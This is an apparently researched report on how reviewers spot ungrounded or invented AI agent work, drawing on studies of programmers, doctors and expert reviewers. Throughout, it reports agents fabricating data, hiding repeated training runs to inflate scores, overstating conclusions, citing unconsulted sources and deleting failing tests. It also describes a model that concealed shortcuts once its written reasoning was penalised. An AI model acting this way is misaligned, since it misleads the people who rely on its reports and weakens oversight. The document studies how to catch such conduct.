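The same sign should help expose data that an agent has made up, but none of these reviewers caught an agent that way. It might help in cases like that of the agent that received an empty dataset and reported 2,400 rows of machine readings. A maintenance engineer would expect a log that size to include a failed sensor or a period when the machine was off, and could ask to see them.

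### Fit with known constraints of the field

Experts also know what is physically possible, what usually goes wrong and how large an effect normally is. Radiotherapists, for example, describe a feeling that something is wrong with a treatment plan. An agent that writes without checking can produce a statement that is plausible on its own but conflicts with what the expert knows. A surveyor who sees a level entrance in a photograph would doubt a claim that the floor is 0.45 m above the street, because that height would need steps or a ramp.

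Epoch AI found a conflict of this kind when it tested agents on its own employees' work. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agent set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. The agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

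The 22% was a real measurement, and tracing it to the agent's files would have confirmed it. But the explanation was ungrounded, because the failures showed only that the models had run out of room. Someone who runs such experiments regularly would suspect the limit first, and could check by raising the limit and rerunning the same questions. This is a single incident, and Hong and colleagues do not describe how the grader noticed the mistake.

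*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in the November round met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. That standard covers the overall quality of the work, so a model can miss it even when its work is entirely grounded.

Developers often notice when AI-written code is too large or complex for the job. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers had stepped in because an agent chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. When a proposed change contained a lot of AI-written code, 57% looked harder at whether it was unnecessarily large or complex. A lack of grounding could cause this excess, because an agent that has not checked what a program already does may duplicate an existing function or add protection against a situation that cannot arise. But an agent that has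 read the whole program may also build too much, so excess code is a weak sign that the agent did not check the existing code.

### Evidence that a reported step took place

A step that was actually carried out usually leaves evidence. A test run produces output, a site visit produces photographs or notes, and an experiment has a number of runs and a spread of results. If the step never happened, the writer can only claim that it did, unless they also invent the evidence.

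In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Wu and colleagues did not ask how developers had noticed these false claims, but they did ask how developers review the code. Most compared it with the requirements (63%) or inspected a line-by-line list of the changes (56%), and 38% relied on automated tests. Only 20% logged or audited what the agent had done. So most of these developers judge the finished product without the one record that would show directly whether the agent performed a step.

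One developer wanted the agent to test its own work and clearly explain what it had changed before asking for approval. Test output can be evidence that a test ran, provided it comes from the testing program and the agent cannot edit it. The explanation is weaker evidence because it comes from the agent whose work is in question.

An agent may also carry out a step in a weaker form than the reader assumes. The agent that built the detector claimed that it beat D3M, an existing method whose code is public. Nguyen noticed that the agent had compared its detector with its own version of D3M, without showing that this version matched the original. If the agent's version was worse, the result would not show that the detector beat D3M. Nguyen asked why the agent had not used the published code, and whether it could at least check its version against that code.

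Steps that an agent took but left out of its report are harder to notice. In Epoch AI's test of new training methods, both of the original agents struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so a useless change will look better if the agent keeps only the best result. If the scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs with a useless change will look about 1.5 points better on average.

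Owen and Bye report that both agents recognised in their working that the repeats would inflate their scores. The agent running Claude Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements. The agent running GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them at all. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but 15% once Owen and Bye excluded gains that did not count and allowed for the method's slower training. Fable's method brought no improvement.

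Owen and Bye had the transcripts, but a reader with only the write-up could at most have noticed that it reported a small improvement and left out the number of attempts and how much scores vary by chance. Checking each number against the files would not have exposed the problem, because every score in the write-up came from a real run.

Sometimes the reader knows firsthand whether the step happened. A doctor can tell that an AI-written note of her own consultation describes an examination she never did, but the next doctor to read the note may notice nothing odd.

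### Conclusions in proportion to results

The agent working on the detector tried several signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal could do better than methods that ignore the model's inner workings. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent had neither a general argument nor a much wider search, either of which could have supported so broad a claim. Kirgis and colleagues found from the log that it had considered six approaches and given up on all of them within the first 14 hours.

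The set-up may have encouraged the leap, because Kirgis and colleagues required each agent to hand in a paper and gave it no way to report that it had failed to answer the question. An agent in that position can present the failure as a discovery. People who demand a finished report from their agents every time may see the same thing, because they have not allowed for "I could not find out" as a result.

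Readers can't reliably detect overreach by looking for missing caveats. During the project, the agents repeatedly sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. Africa found the resulting prose "dense and heavily hedged", to the point of hiding what the agent had done. Nguyen praised the detector paper for documenting its limitations, sometimes to excess, but still rejected its main conclusion. Comparing the boldest sentence in the introduction with the list of what the agent tried is more useful than counting caveats.

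The AI reviewer noticed many of the same faults as the human experts. For example, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not mean that all others would fail. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Africa and Nguyen centred their reviews on the hand-picked data and the unsupported leap. A list of signs therefore captures only part of their skill, because they also knew which signs mattered.

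Africa and Nguyen's reviews are limited evidence because they cover only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way, which may have made them harsher. Their main complaint was that the agents had concluded too much from real results, so the study offers better examples of disproportionate conclusions than of invented evidence.

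### What ordinary users notice

Most people who use AI have no specialist knowledge of the subject they ask about. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people about ChatGPT in December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all were in Germany and Switzerland. The paper defines a hallucination as an output that sounds plausible but is factually wrong. Of the 187 respondents who used such systems, 68% said they had encountered one. Among those, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. One respondent wrote that answers were "inconsistent or simply wrong".

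These users mostly noticed that an answer was bad. The expert reviewers also asked what a claim was based on. They asked which procedure had produced a table, why the work used these five traits, and why it used a copy of the rival method. Such questions can expose a claim that is true but ungrounded, which a user who waits for a visible error will accept. The survey could not have picked up such claims, because its definition of hallucinations covered only false ones.

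It also could not count the false claims that people missed. Another 14% were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and one of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Many of the 18% who said they had never encountered one may also have missed some.

The contrast with experts is suggestive but rough, because the users described their past experience in a few words, while Africa and Nguyen wrote long reviews of papers on questions they had worked on for months. Practitioners also struggle to spot problems in plausible-looking code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers found this difficult, and 39% said that agents often produced plausible but incorrect output.

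### Signs of AI authorship

Readers who distrust AI work often look for words that AI favours, very regular paragraphs and a uniform tone. These signs may help them guess that an AI wrote the text, but not whether anyone checked its claims. A report by a human surveyor who never visited the site may show none of them.

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the signs of authorship systematically by asking 15 language models to classify 1,000 human texts and 15,000 AI-written ones and to explain each decision. The best model was right 99.2% of the time. The task did not require the models to know whether any statement in the texts was true or had a source.

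In their explanations, the models associated structured, generic writing with AI. Specific detail could lead a model to mistake an AI text for a human one, and the models cited coherence as a reason for either verdict. People use similar signs. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which human judges relied on vocabulary, structure, grammar and originality, and the same feature could lead to different judgements.

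Generic writing belongs to both sets of signs, which makes them easy to confuse. A passage may be generic because its author had no contact with the case, or because the author, human or AI, writes everything that way. The surveyor can separate the two by asking what the passage should contain if someone had done the work. An account of an inspection should include details of the building, so their absence is a sign that it lacks grounding, but a general introduction to flood risk doesn't need them.

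Specific detail causes the opposite mistake, because the invented floor height and inspection date make the flood report read more like the work of someone who went there.

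## How far the signs can be trusted

A missing survey gives the reader of the flood-risk report a reason to worry. The strength of that reason depends on how often a survey is also missing from reports by people who did the work. The reviewers and developers who described such signs did not count those cases. A short calculation shows why the count matters, and why the same sign can be worth acting on in one office and almost useless in another.

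### What a single cue is worth

The calculation starts with the odds that a piece of work is ungrounded before anyone has read it. If 20% of work is ungrounded, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Noticing a cue then changes the odds as follows:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A cue's *likelihood ratio* is the share of ungrounded work that shows the cue, divided by the share of grounded work that shows it. A cue with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

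In an invented example, 60% of ungrounded inspection reports name no inspector, and so do 15% of grounded ones, because some surveyors are careless. A missing name is therefore four times as common in ungrounded reports. If 20% of reports are ungrounded, a missing name raises the odds that a report is ungrounded from 0.25 to 1, which is a 50% chance. If only 2% are ungrounded, it raises the chance to about 7.5%. The table gives these cases as counts per 1,000 reports and adds one in which newer agents usually make up a name.

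| Invented case | Ungrounded reports with no name | Grounded reports with no name | Chance that a report with no name is ungrounded | Chance that a report with a name is ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of reports are ungrounded | 120 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 2% of reports are ungrounded | 12 of 20 | 147 of 980 | 7.5% | 1% |
| 20% are ungrounded, but agents usually make up a name | 40 of 200 | 120 of 800 | 25% | 19% |

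Real rates of ungrounded work differ at least as much as the invented ones. They were 15 to 20% of claims for the web-searching assistants and 0.6% of answers for the retrained customer-support agent. If a cue had a likelihood ratio of 4, a flagged claim from the assistants would have a 41 to 50% chance of lacking support, compared with a little over 2% for a flagged answer from the support agent.

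A check can be worthwhile even when the chance of a problem is low. If a phone call to confirm the inspection costs £20, and relying on an invented inspection costs £400 on average, the call is worth making whenever the chance that the inspection was invented exceeds 5%. When 2% of reports are ungrounded, the insurer should call only about the reports with no name. When 20% are ungrounded, the chance exceeds 5% even for reports with a name, so the insurer should call about every report.

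Several cues together can justify more suspicion than one. If the report also lacks a date, and that cue has a ratio of 4 too, the odds rise sixteenfold, and a 2% chance becomes about 25%. The neonatal nurses reasoned similarly when they waited for several signs before calling a doctor. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent within each kind of report. A surveyor's template that has no space for a name may have no space for a date either, and if the two are always missing together, the missing date adds no evidence.

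### Skill and suspicion

A reviewer can catch a lot of ungrounded work just by distrusting everything. Signal detection theory separates that general suspicion from skill. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on how language models decide when to act, sets out the standard version. An observer weighs the evidence and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. For a reviewer, a *hit* is calling ungrounded work suspect, and a *false alarm* is calling grounded work suspect. Two formulas use these rates:

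d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the observer tells grounded work from ungrounded work, and is 0 when the observer can't tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before calling work ungrounded, and is positive when the observer is reluctant to do so. The formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of work, which is at best roughly true.

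A reviewer who flags every report with no named inspector, and no others, flags 60% of ungrounded reports and 15% of grounded ones. Her d′ is about 1.29 and her c about 0.39. A more suspicious colleague who flags 85% of ungrounded reports and 40% of grounded ones has the same d′, but his c is about −0.39. In 1,000 reports, 200 of them ungrounded, she catches 120 ungrounded reports and wrongly flags 120 grounded ones, while he catches 170 and wrongly flags 320. A manager who counted only the catches would wrongly conclude that he was better at telling ungrounded reports from grounded ones.

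*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments on people, changing the rewards changes the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a signal, but not what they can perceive. Telling staff they will be held responsible for every missed error may therefore make them flag more work without making them better at telling which work contains errors.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports these measurements for a related task, recognising AI teammates. In the study, 786 people worked by text chat in groups of three, without being told that some members were AI agents. Afterwards, they judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of 0.117, which is statistically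 indistinguishable from zero. About 44% of all teammates were AI, compared with 47% of those whom participants labelled as AI.

A computer could very accurately classify the teammates as human or AI from their behavior in the conversation, so valid cues were available. The participants instead relied on quick replies, fluent wording and a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was human. Those who knew more about AI did not do measurably better. The participants had no special expertise, and they were judging whether a teammate was human, not whether a piece of work was grounded. Still, reviewers of AI work could make the same mistake and trust familiar cues instead of better ones.

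### Fluent prose and citations

A reassuring sign should lower a reader's suspicion only if it is less common in ungrounded work than in grounded work. Fluency is almost equally common in both, because agents write fluently whether or not they have checked anything. Suppose 20% of reports are ungrounded, and 98% of grounded reports and 95% of ungrounded ones are fluent. A fluent report would then still have a 19.5% chance of being ungrounded.

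Citations are more useful, but mainly to a reader who opens them. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's account of tests on its Mythos Preview model, lists "citing unconsulted sources" among the misbehaviour observed. Such a source may be real and even relevant, so the reader has to check that it contains the claim as well as that it exists. Even then, the agent may have written the claim first and found the source later.

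Checking a few citations gives more reassurance than it should, because invented references are usually a small minority and easy to miss. If 3 of 40 references are invented and a reader checks 5 at random, all 5 will be real about two times in three. It is better to check the references that the conclusion depends on, since those matter most if they are false.

### Four shortcuts among experienced developers

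People who know agents well also rely on reassuring signs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer.

The developers set limits for the agents in advance, drafted plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agents work. Reviewing was hard because they understood the agents' code less well than their own. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, since the agent might have changed something else. They had come to rely on four shortcuts.

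One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. A developer explained, "I just look at the plan", and did not care what the agent did in between. Many had put effort into drafting these plans, so they had some reason to expect the agent to follow them. But a plan comes before the work, so it can't show that the work was done. The flood agent might plan to read the floor height from a survey, fail to find one and write 0.45 m anyway, and a reader who saw only the plan would believe the figure came from a survey.

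Some developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One always had the agent run the tests and show the results, because reading those was easier than reading the code. Several added that the guarantee depended on the quality of the tests. One argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the test cases and could guarantee that the cases covered the whole specification.

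This shortcut has the best basis of the four, because a test run is a form of measurement. Code that passes is grounded in whatever the tests cover, provided the results come from the testing program. But passing is no evidence against a silent defect, which the available tests cannot reveal. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both. For example, if it assumes a floor height of 0.45 m in a program for pricing flood insurance, and then tests for the price that follows from 0.45 m, the test will pass. *Reward Hacking* lists cases in which a model deleted failing tests instead of fixing them.

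The developers also trusted a quick look to reveal problems. One scanned the list of functions for any that seemed unnecessary, then compared the agent's stated reasons with the changes it had made. Another asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were there and properly connected. A quick look can catch a missing file or a pointless function, but it is less useful for catching an invented reason, because the agent wrote the reasons as well as the code. A third developer thought that about 10% of the time agents were wrong about why they had done something, and that they were so confident that "you don't get to know".

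The last shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know. One developer who did not know a code library said, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Someone who has just learned a language can follow what a line does without knowing what an experienced programmer would find odd about it.

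One developer gave the same task to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents would make different mistakes. But two agents that guess the usual floor height will both answer 0.45 m. Two of the Claude agents in the study of gene questions would often have agreed even if neither had looked at any data.

### The case for shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. During the analysis, one of them had seen the shortcuts as risky habits and another had seen them as ways of coping. They settled on calling them imperfect but necessary for a good-enough review. They draw on *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention sensibly look for a good-enough option rather than the best one. Agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, so reviewers who were required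 to check all of it would have to either give up the agents or pretend to have read everything.

The developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Most split their work into small tasks, where a quick look covers more of what could go wrong. As with the £20 phone call, checking is worthwhile when the likely loss exceeds the time or money spent on it.

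That reasoning requires a rough idea of how often the agent's work is unsound and how often the shortcut catches it. The interviews measured neither rate, and the developers may not have known them. Someone who stops reading code after the tests pass may learn about a missed defect months later or never, so they don't get the quick, clear feedback that makes intuition trustworthy.

The shortcuts also overlap. The same agent produces the plan, the summary, the diagram and often the tests, so one wrong assumption can affect them all, and four reassuring signs may be little better evidence than one. Deferring to the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to justify as a way to save effort, because the decision to skip a check then depends on what the reviewer doesn't know rather than on how much is at stake. That justification is also weaker for long tasks, since these developers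 mostly delegated small ones and three of them treated a long run or conversation as a warning sign in itself.

### Why cues expire

A good cue can stop working. In the invented example, newer agents usually make up an inspector's name, so only 20% of ungrounded reports lack one. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.33 and d′ from 1.29 to about 0.19. A reviewer who still relies on the cue misses 160 of the 200 ungrounded reports instead of 80. Because she flags 160 reports in total instead of 240, she may conclude that the agents have become more careful.

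Yuan and colleagues measured this kind of decline in signs of AI authorship, using language models as judges. Judges from 2024 and 2025 missed about 40% of AI texts from their own time or earlier, and 48% of those written by 2026 models. They wrongly flagged 36.5% of the human texts, which were the same throughout. Applying the formula to these averages gives a d′ of about 0.6 for the older AI texts and 0.4 for the newer ones. Judges from 2026 did much better, but they also missed more of the newest texts (13.4%) than of the older ones (6 to 7%). A person who learned the signs from older texts could fall behind in the same way.

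People remove cues as well. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from December 2024 and January 2025 with 19 people who used AI at work, in fields such as law, software and marketing. Many considered removing traces of AI a professional skill. A university lecturer had a list of words that suggest a student has used AI, such as "delves" and "underscores", and avoided them in his own writing. A software engineer recognised ChatGPT's code by its many explanatory comments, which anyone can delete.

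Xia and colleagues distinguish two motives for this editing: *concealment*, where workers hide their use of AI because they fear being judged for it, and *critique*, where they correct output they think is not good enough. The same person may do both, but the two affect the signs differently. A worker who replaces a generic paragraph with facts from the client's file removes both the sign and the fault, while one who only changes the wording leaves the fault in place and makes it harder to see.

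Training can have the second effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which penalising a model's written reasoning reduced its open mentions of shortcuts. However, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Which cues should last longest

The difference between critique and concealment suggests that cues that depend on whether the agent examined the case should stay useful longer than cues that depend on style. An agent can drop a favourite word or vary its paragraphs without learning anything about the office building. To supply the floor height from a survey, it has to find and read the survey, which grounds the claim. If the cue disappears for that reason, it hasn't failed, because the agent has corrected the fault.

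The workplace interviews offer some support for this. A woman who wrote bids for contracts said she could tell when colleagues had pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, because it could not "read between the lines" or judge which points to emphasise. That sign is harder to remove than the word "delves", which a writer can find with a search, because removing it requires knowing the client. But nobody tested whether she was right, and she was describing the systems of two years ago. The comparison of eight agent systems also suggests that unsupported claims persist as agents improve, but readers may still lose the ability to notice them.

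The main objection is that an agent can invent signs of contact. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one model treated the sensory details and personal memories in an AI-written text about cities as evidence of lived experience. A newer model described the same passage as stock travel phrases with a decorative anecdote. Details that merely sound like first-hand experience are style cues, and they should become unreliable as other style cues do.

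The harder a checkable detail is for an agent to guess, the more strongly a correct value suggests that the report is grounded. Suppose that 20% of reports are ungrounded and that grounded reports get each detail right 95% of the time. If a third of such offices have a floor height of 0.45 m, an agent that guesses this figure will be right a third of the time, so a match lowers the chance that the report is ungrounded only from 20% to about 8%. For a detail that an agent would guess correctly once in fifty tries, such as the exact height of the lowest electrical socket, a match lowers the chance to about 0.5%. A mismatch is a warning in both cases, although surveyors make mistakes too.

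An agent may also have contact with only part of the case. The flood agent did read the river gauge, and its accurate figure of 4.10 m may make the whole report look well researched. But that figure is no evidence that anyone inspected the building, so a reader needs to look for signs of contact behind each important claim.

Researchers could test the argument directly by collecting reports from several generations of agents, tracing every claim through the logs, and calculating d′ for each cue in each generation. Studies so far have tracked signs of authorship this way but not signs of contact, so the case for contact cues rests mostly on what it would take to fake them. Readers also need to know more about the subject to use contact cues. Anyone can look for "delves", but the 0.45 m step would look wrong only to someone who knows that the entrance is level. The building's caretaker would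 notice it immediately, but an underwriter in another city would have to ask for a photograph.

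## From suspicion to a caught error

An underwriter who asks for a photograph of the entrance has a suspicion and a way to test it, but she has not caught anything yet. Catching an error in AI work takes four steps, and a reader can fail at any of them:

1. Suspect a particular weakness. A feeling that the report is off doesn't tell her where to look, but "nobody measured this floor" does.
2. Produce evidence that could expose it. A photograph of the entrance could, but a photograph of the roof could not.
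3. Read the evidence correctly. The photograph is no help if she sees only an ordinary office and misses that the entrance is level.
4. Repair the work. If she deletes the floor height but keeps "The overall risk is low", which depended on it, the report is still ungrounded.

### Where 36 programmers lost the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced programmers through these steps. The 36 participants each used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' bills or merging overlapping class times. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed ready-made checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it passed those checks but had a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their instructions included a warning that the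 checks covered only basic functionality.

One of the 72 silent-defect tasks produced no usable result. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the other 71, or 39%. The researchers used messages, test code and logs to work out how far each attempt got:

| Step reached | Tasks | What happened to those that did not get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the ready-made checks | 65 of 71 | 6 relied on the ready-made checks alone |
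| A check on a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 stayed generic and missed the defect; 2 fixed it anyway |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 5 had the evidence but did not see what it meant |
| Repair | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but did not fix it |

In the two exceptions, participants fixed the defect by inspecting and editing the code or through a generic check.

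Only six of the 43 failures involved no extra checking. More than half came from participants who checked without a particular weakness in mind, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. Participants who tested a risk specific to the task fixed the defect 65% of the time, while the rest fixed 2 of 31. Better programmers probably choose better tests and make better repairs, so the choice of test may not account for the whole difference.

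These defects were errors rather than missing support, and the participants had a full list of requirements to check the code against. Someone reading the flood report has no such list for the building, so she may find it harder to think of the right check.

### Choosing a check that can fail

In the billing task, the agent had to combine approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. The defective code treated a refund as a cancellation and ignored it instead of subtracting it. With invented amounts, three tests would give these results:

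| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of £50 | £50 | £50 |
| An approved charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £30 | £50 | £50 |
| An approved charge of £50 and a refund of £50 | £0 | £50 |

The second test is sensible because the requirements mention cancellations, but only the third exposes the defect. Participants could also find it by reading the code, and they fixed it in 9 of 12 attempts. They did worst on the class times, where the defective code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Only 1 of 12 attempts succeeded, perhaps because few people think to test that boundary.

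*Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) summarises software testers' general account of why a test can run and still miss a fault. To reveal the fault, the test has to run the faulty code, the fault has to put the program into a wrong state, and that state has to affect the output. Then someone or something has to compare the output with the right answer.

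A billing test without a refund fails the first condition. A refund of £0 runs the faulty code but leaves the total correct. If the program reported only whether a member owed money, a £50 charge with a £20 refund would produce the same answer with or without the defect. A programmer who sees a total of £50 can't tell that it is wrong unless she knows it should be zero. Checks on a written report can fail in the same ways. For example, an underwriter who confirms the river level learns nothing about the floor.

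Some participants let the agent choose the tests. One said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases", and another ran tests the agent had written. By contrast, a participant whose program had to merge tags regardless of capitalization noticed that the supplied example didn't test this. The participant tested that case, and the code failed.

Agents do not reliably find their own errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on programs that gained features in stages. After a stage went wrong, the agent never noticed the error in 94.9% of cases. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. When an agent's checks covered every stated requirement, its code passed separate acceptance tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some.

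The agents also dismissed evidence against their work. The agent's final checks failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated or had been there before. An agent may do better if someone asks specifically about refunds, but the suspicion then comes from that person.

### Reading what the check shows

In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of these nobody recognised the defect. Four of the five were among the 15 such attempts in the first of the study's two rounds, and only one was among the 20 in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One had expected to pass all three but failed one, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions".

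Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they were no more likely to do extra checking. After allowing for differences between tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues found clear improvements in recognition and repair, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were small enough to be due to chance. Someone who expects a trap may be more likely to blame an odd total on the code than on her own test setup. Without a false-alarm rate for the correct code, we can't rule out that the improvement reflects greater suspicion rather than greater skill.

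A reader can also overlook a contradiction when all the evidence is on the page. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong final yes-or-no conclusion. Many participants accepted the wrong conclusion, though some saw the problem, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

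Detection varied with the length of the answer. The researchers estimated that people rejected 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. People also rejected about 28% of the short correct answers, so they could not tell right from wrong at that length.

This is weak evidence that medium-length answers are best. Friedman and colleagues sorted existing answers into three groups by length, with only seven wrong answers across all three, and the margins of error overlap. Longer answers also took more time to read. Even the longest had only 150 words, far fewer than a typical agent's report.

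### Confidence, effort and skill

The programmers were usually confident in their code even when they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed it over. Average confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. So a reviewer who feels she has checked less thoroughly than usual has a reason to look again, but a manager can't use such ratings to tell which of two reviewers is more careful.

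Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went to repairing it. On the tasks where they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish successful attempts from failures.

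Detection rose with self-rated skill in Python, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that knowing the subject helps people check an agent's work more than experience with agents does. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the tasks were much smaller than real software projects. One participant also admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

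A larger experiment found no such advantage for skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short Python functions, each with an AI-written *assertion*, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result and raises an error if it is not. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

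If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3. The programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but leaned towards accepting both. Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted their accuracy. They judged a single line, while participants in the agent study could run tests and had to fix the code. Skill may matter more for testing and fixing code, or the trend in the agent study may be misleading because it included few beginners and advanced programmers.

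One incorrect assertion fooled 90% of those who saw it. The function listed, without repeats, the items that two lists had in common. The assertion looked right but failed when the first list contained a repeated item. As with the refund, the programmer had to think of an example in which correct and incorrect code would behave differently.

AI-written explanations of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Explanations that left out one of an assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact explanations, and made people more confident than they were with no explanation. A reader who asks an agent to explain a doubtful claim may also become more confident without getting better at judging it.

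Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while making 50 judgements. When they decided an assertion was wrong, the programmers usually worked through an example that would make it fail. Most used the example to confirm a suspicion they already had, so someone with no initial doubt might never look for one. Intuition played a part in 12 judgements, and 7 of those were mistaken. This does not show that intuition caused the mistakes, because people may turn to intuition when the problem is hard. The code in both parts of the study was very short, and the assertions came from much older models.

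### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake can make a person more suspicious. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore expected programmers to check more carefully after the agent's code had visibly failed.

Overall, the visible failures made no difference. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of the 11 (9%) that came after one correct task in between.

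The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the 11 attempts came from only six people. A success may have made them less alert. That alone would not explain why they did so much worse than the 39% for defects that came before a visible failure, so some of the drop may be chance.

### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

Doctors with years of training also miss errors in AI drafts. Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which 20 primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the replies contained errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis,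 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one caught all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, while 35 to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited it but left the error in. Like the programmers who ran generic checks, they worked on the draft without addressing its fault.

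Only five doctors caught the mistake about the sick child. The draft gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, so a doctor had to recognise from the patient's message that it left out a dangerous possibility. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. The patients were fictitious and the sample was small. No group of doctors answered the same messages without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes doctors would have made on their own.

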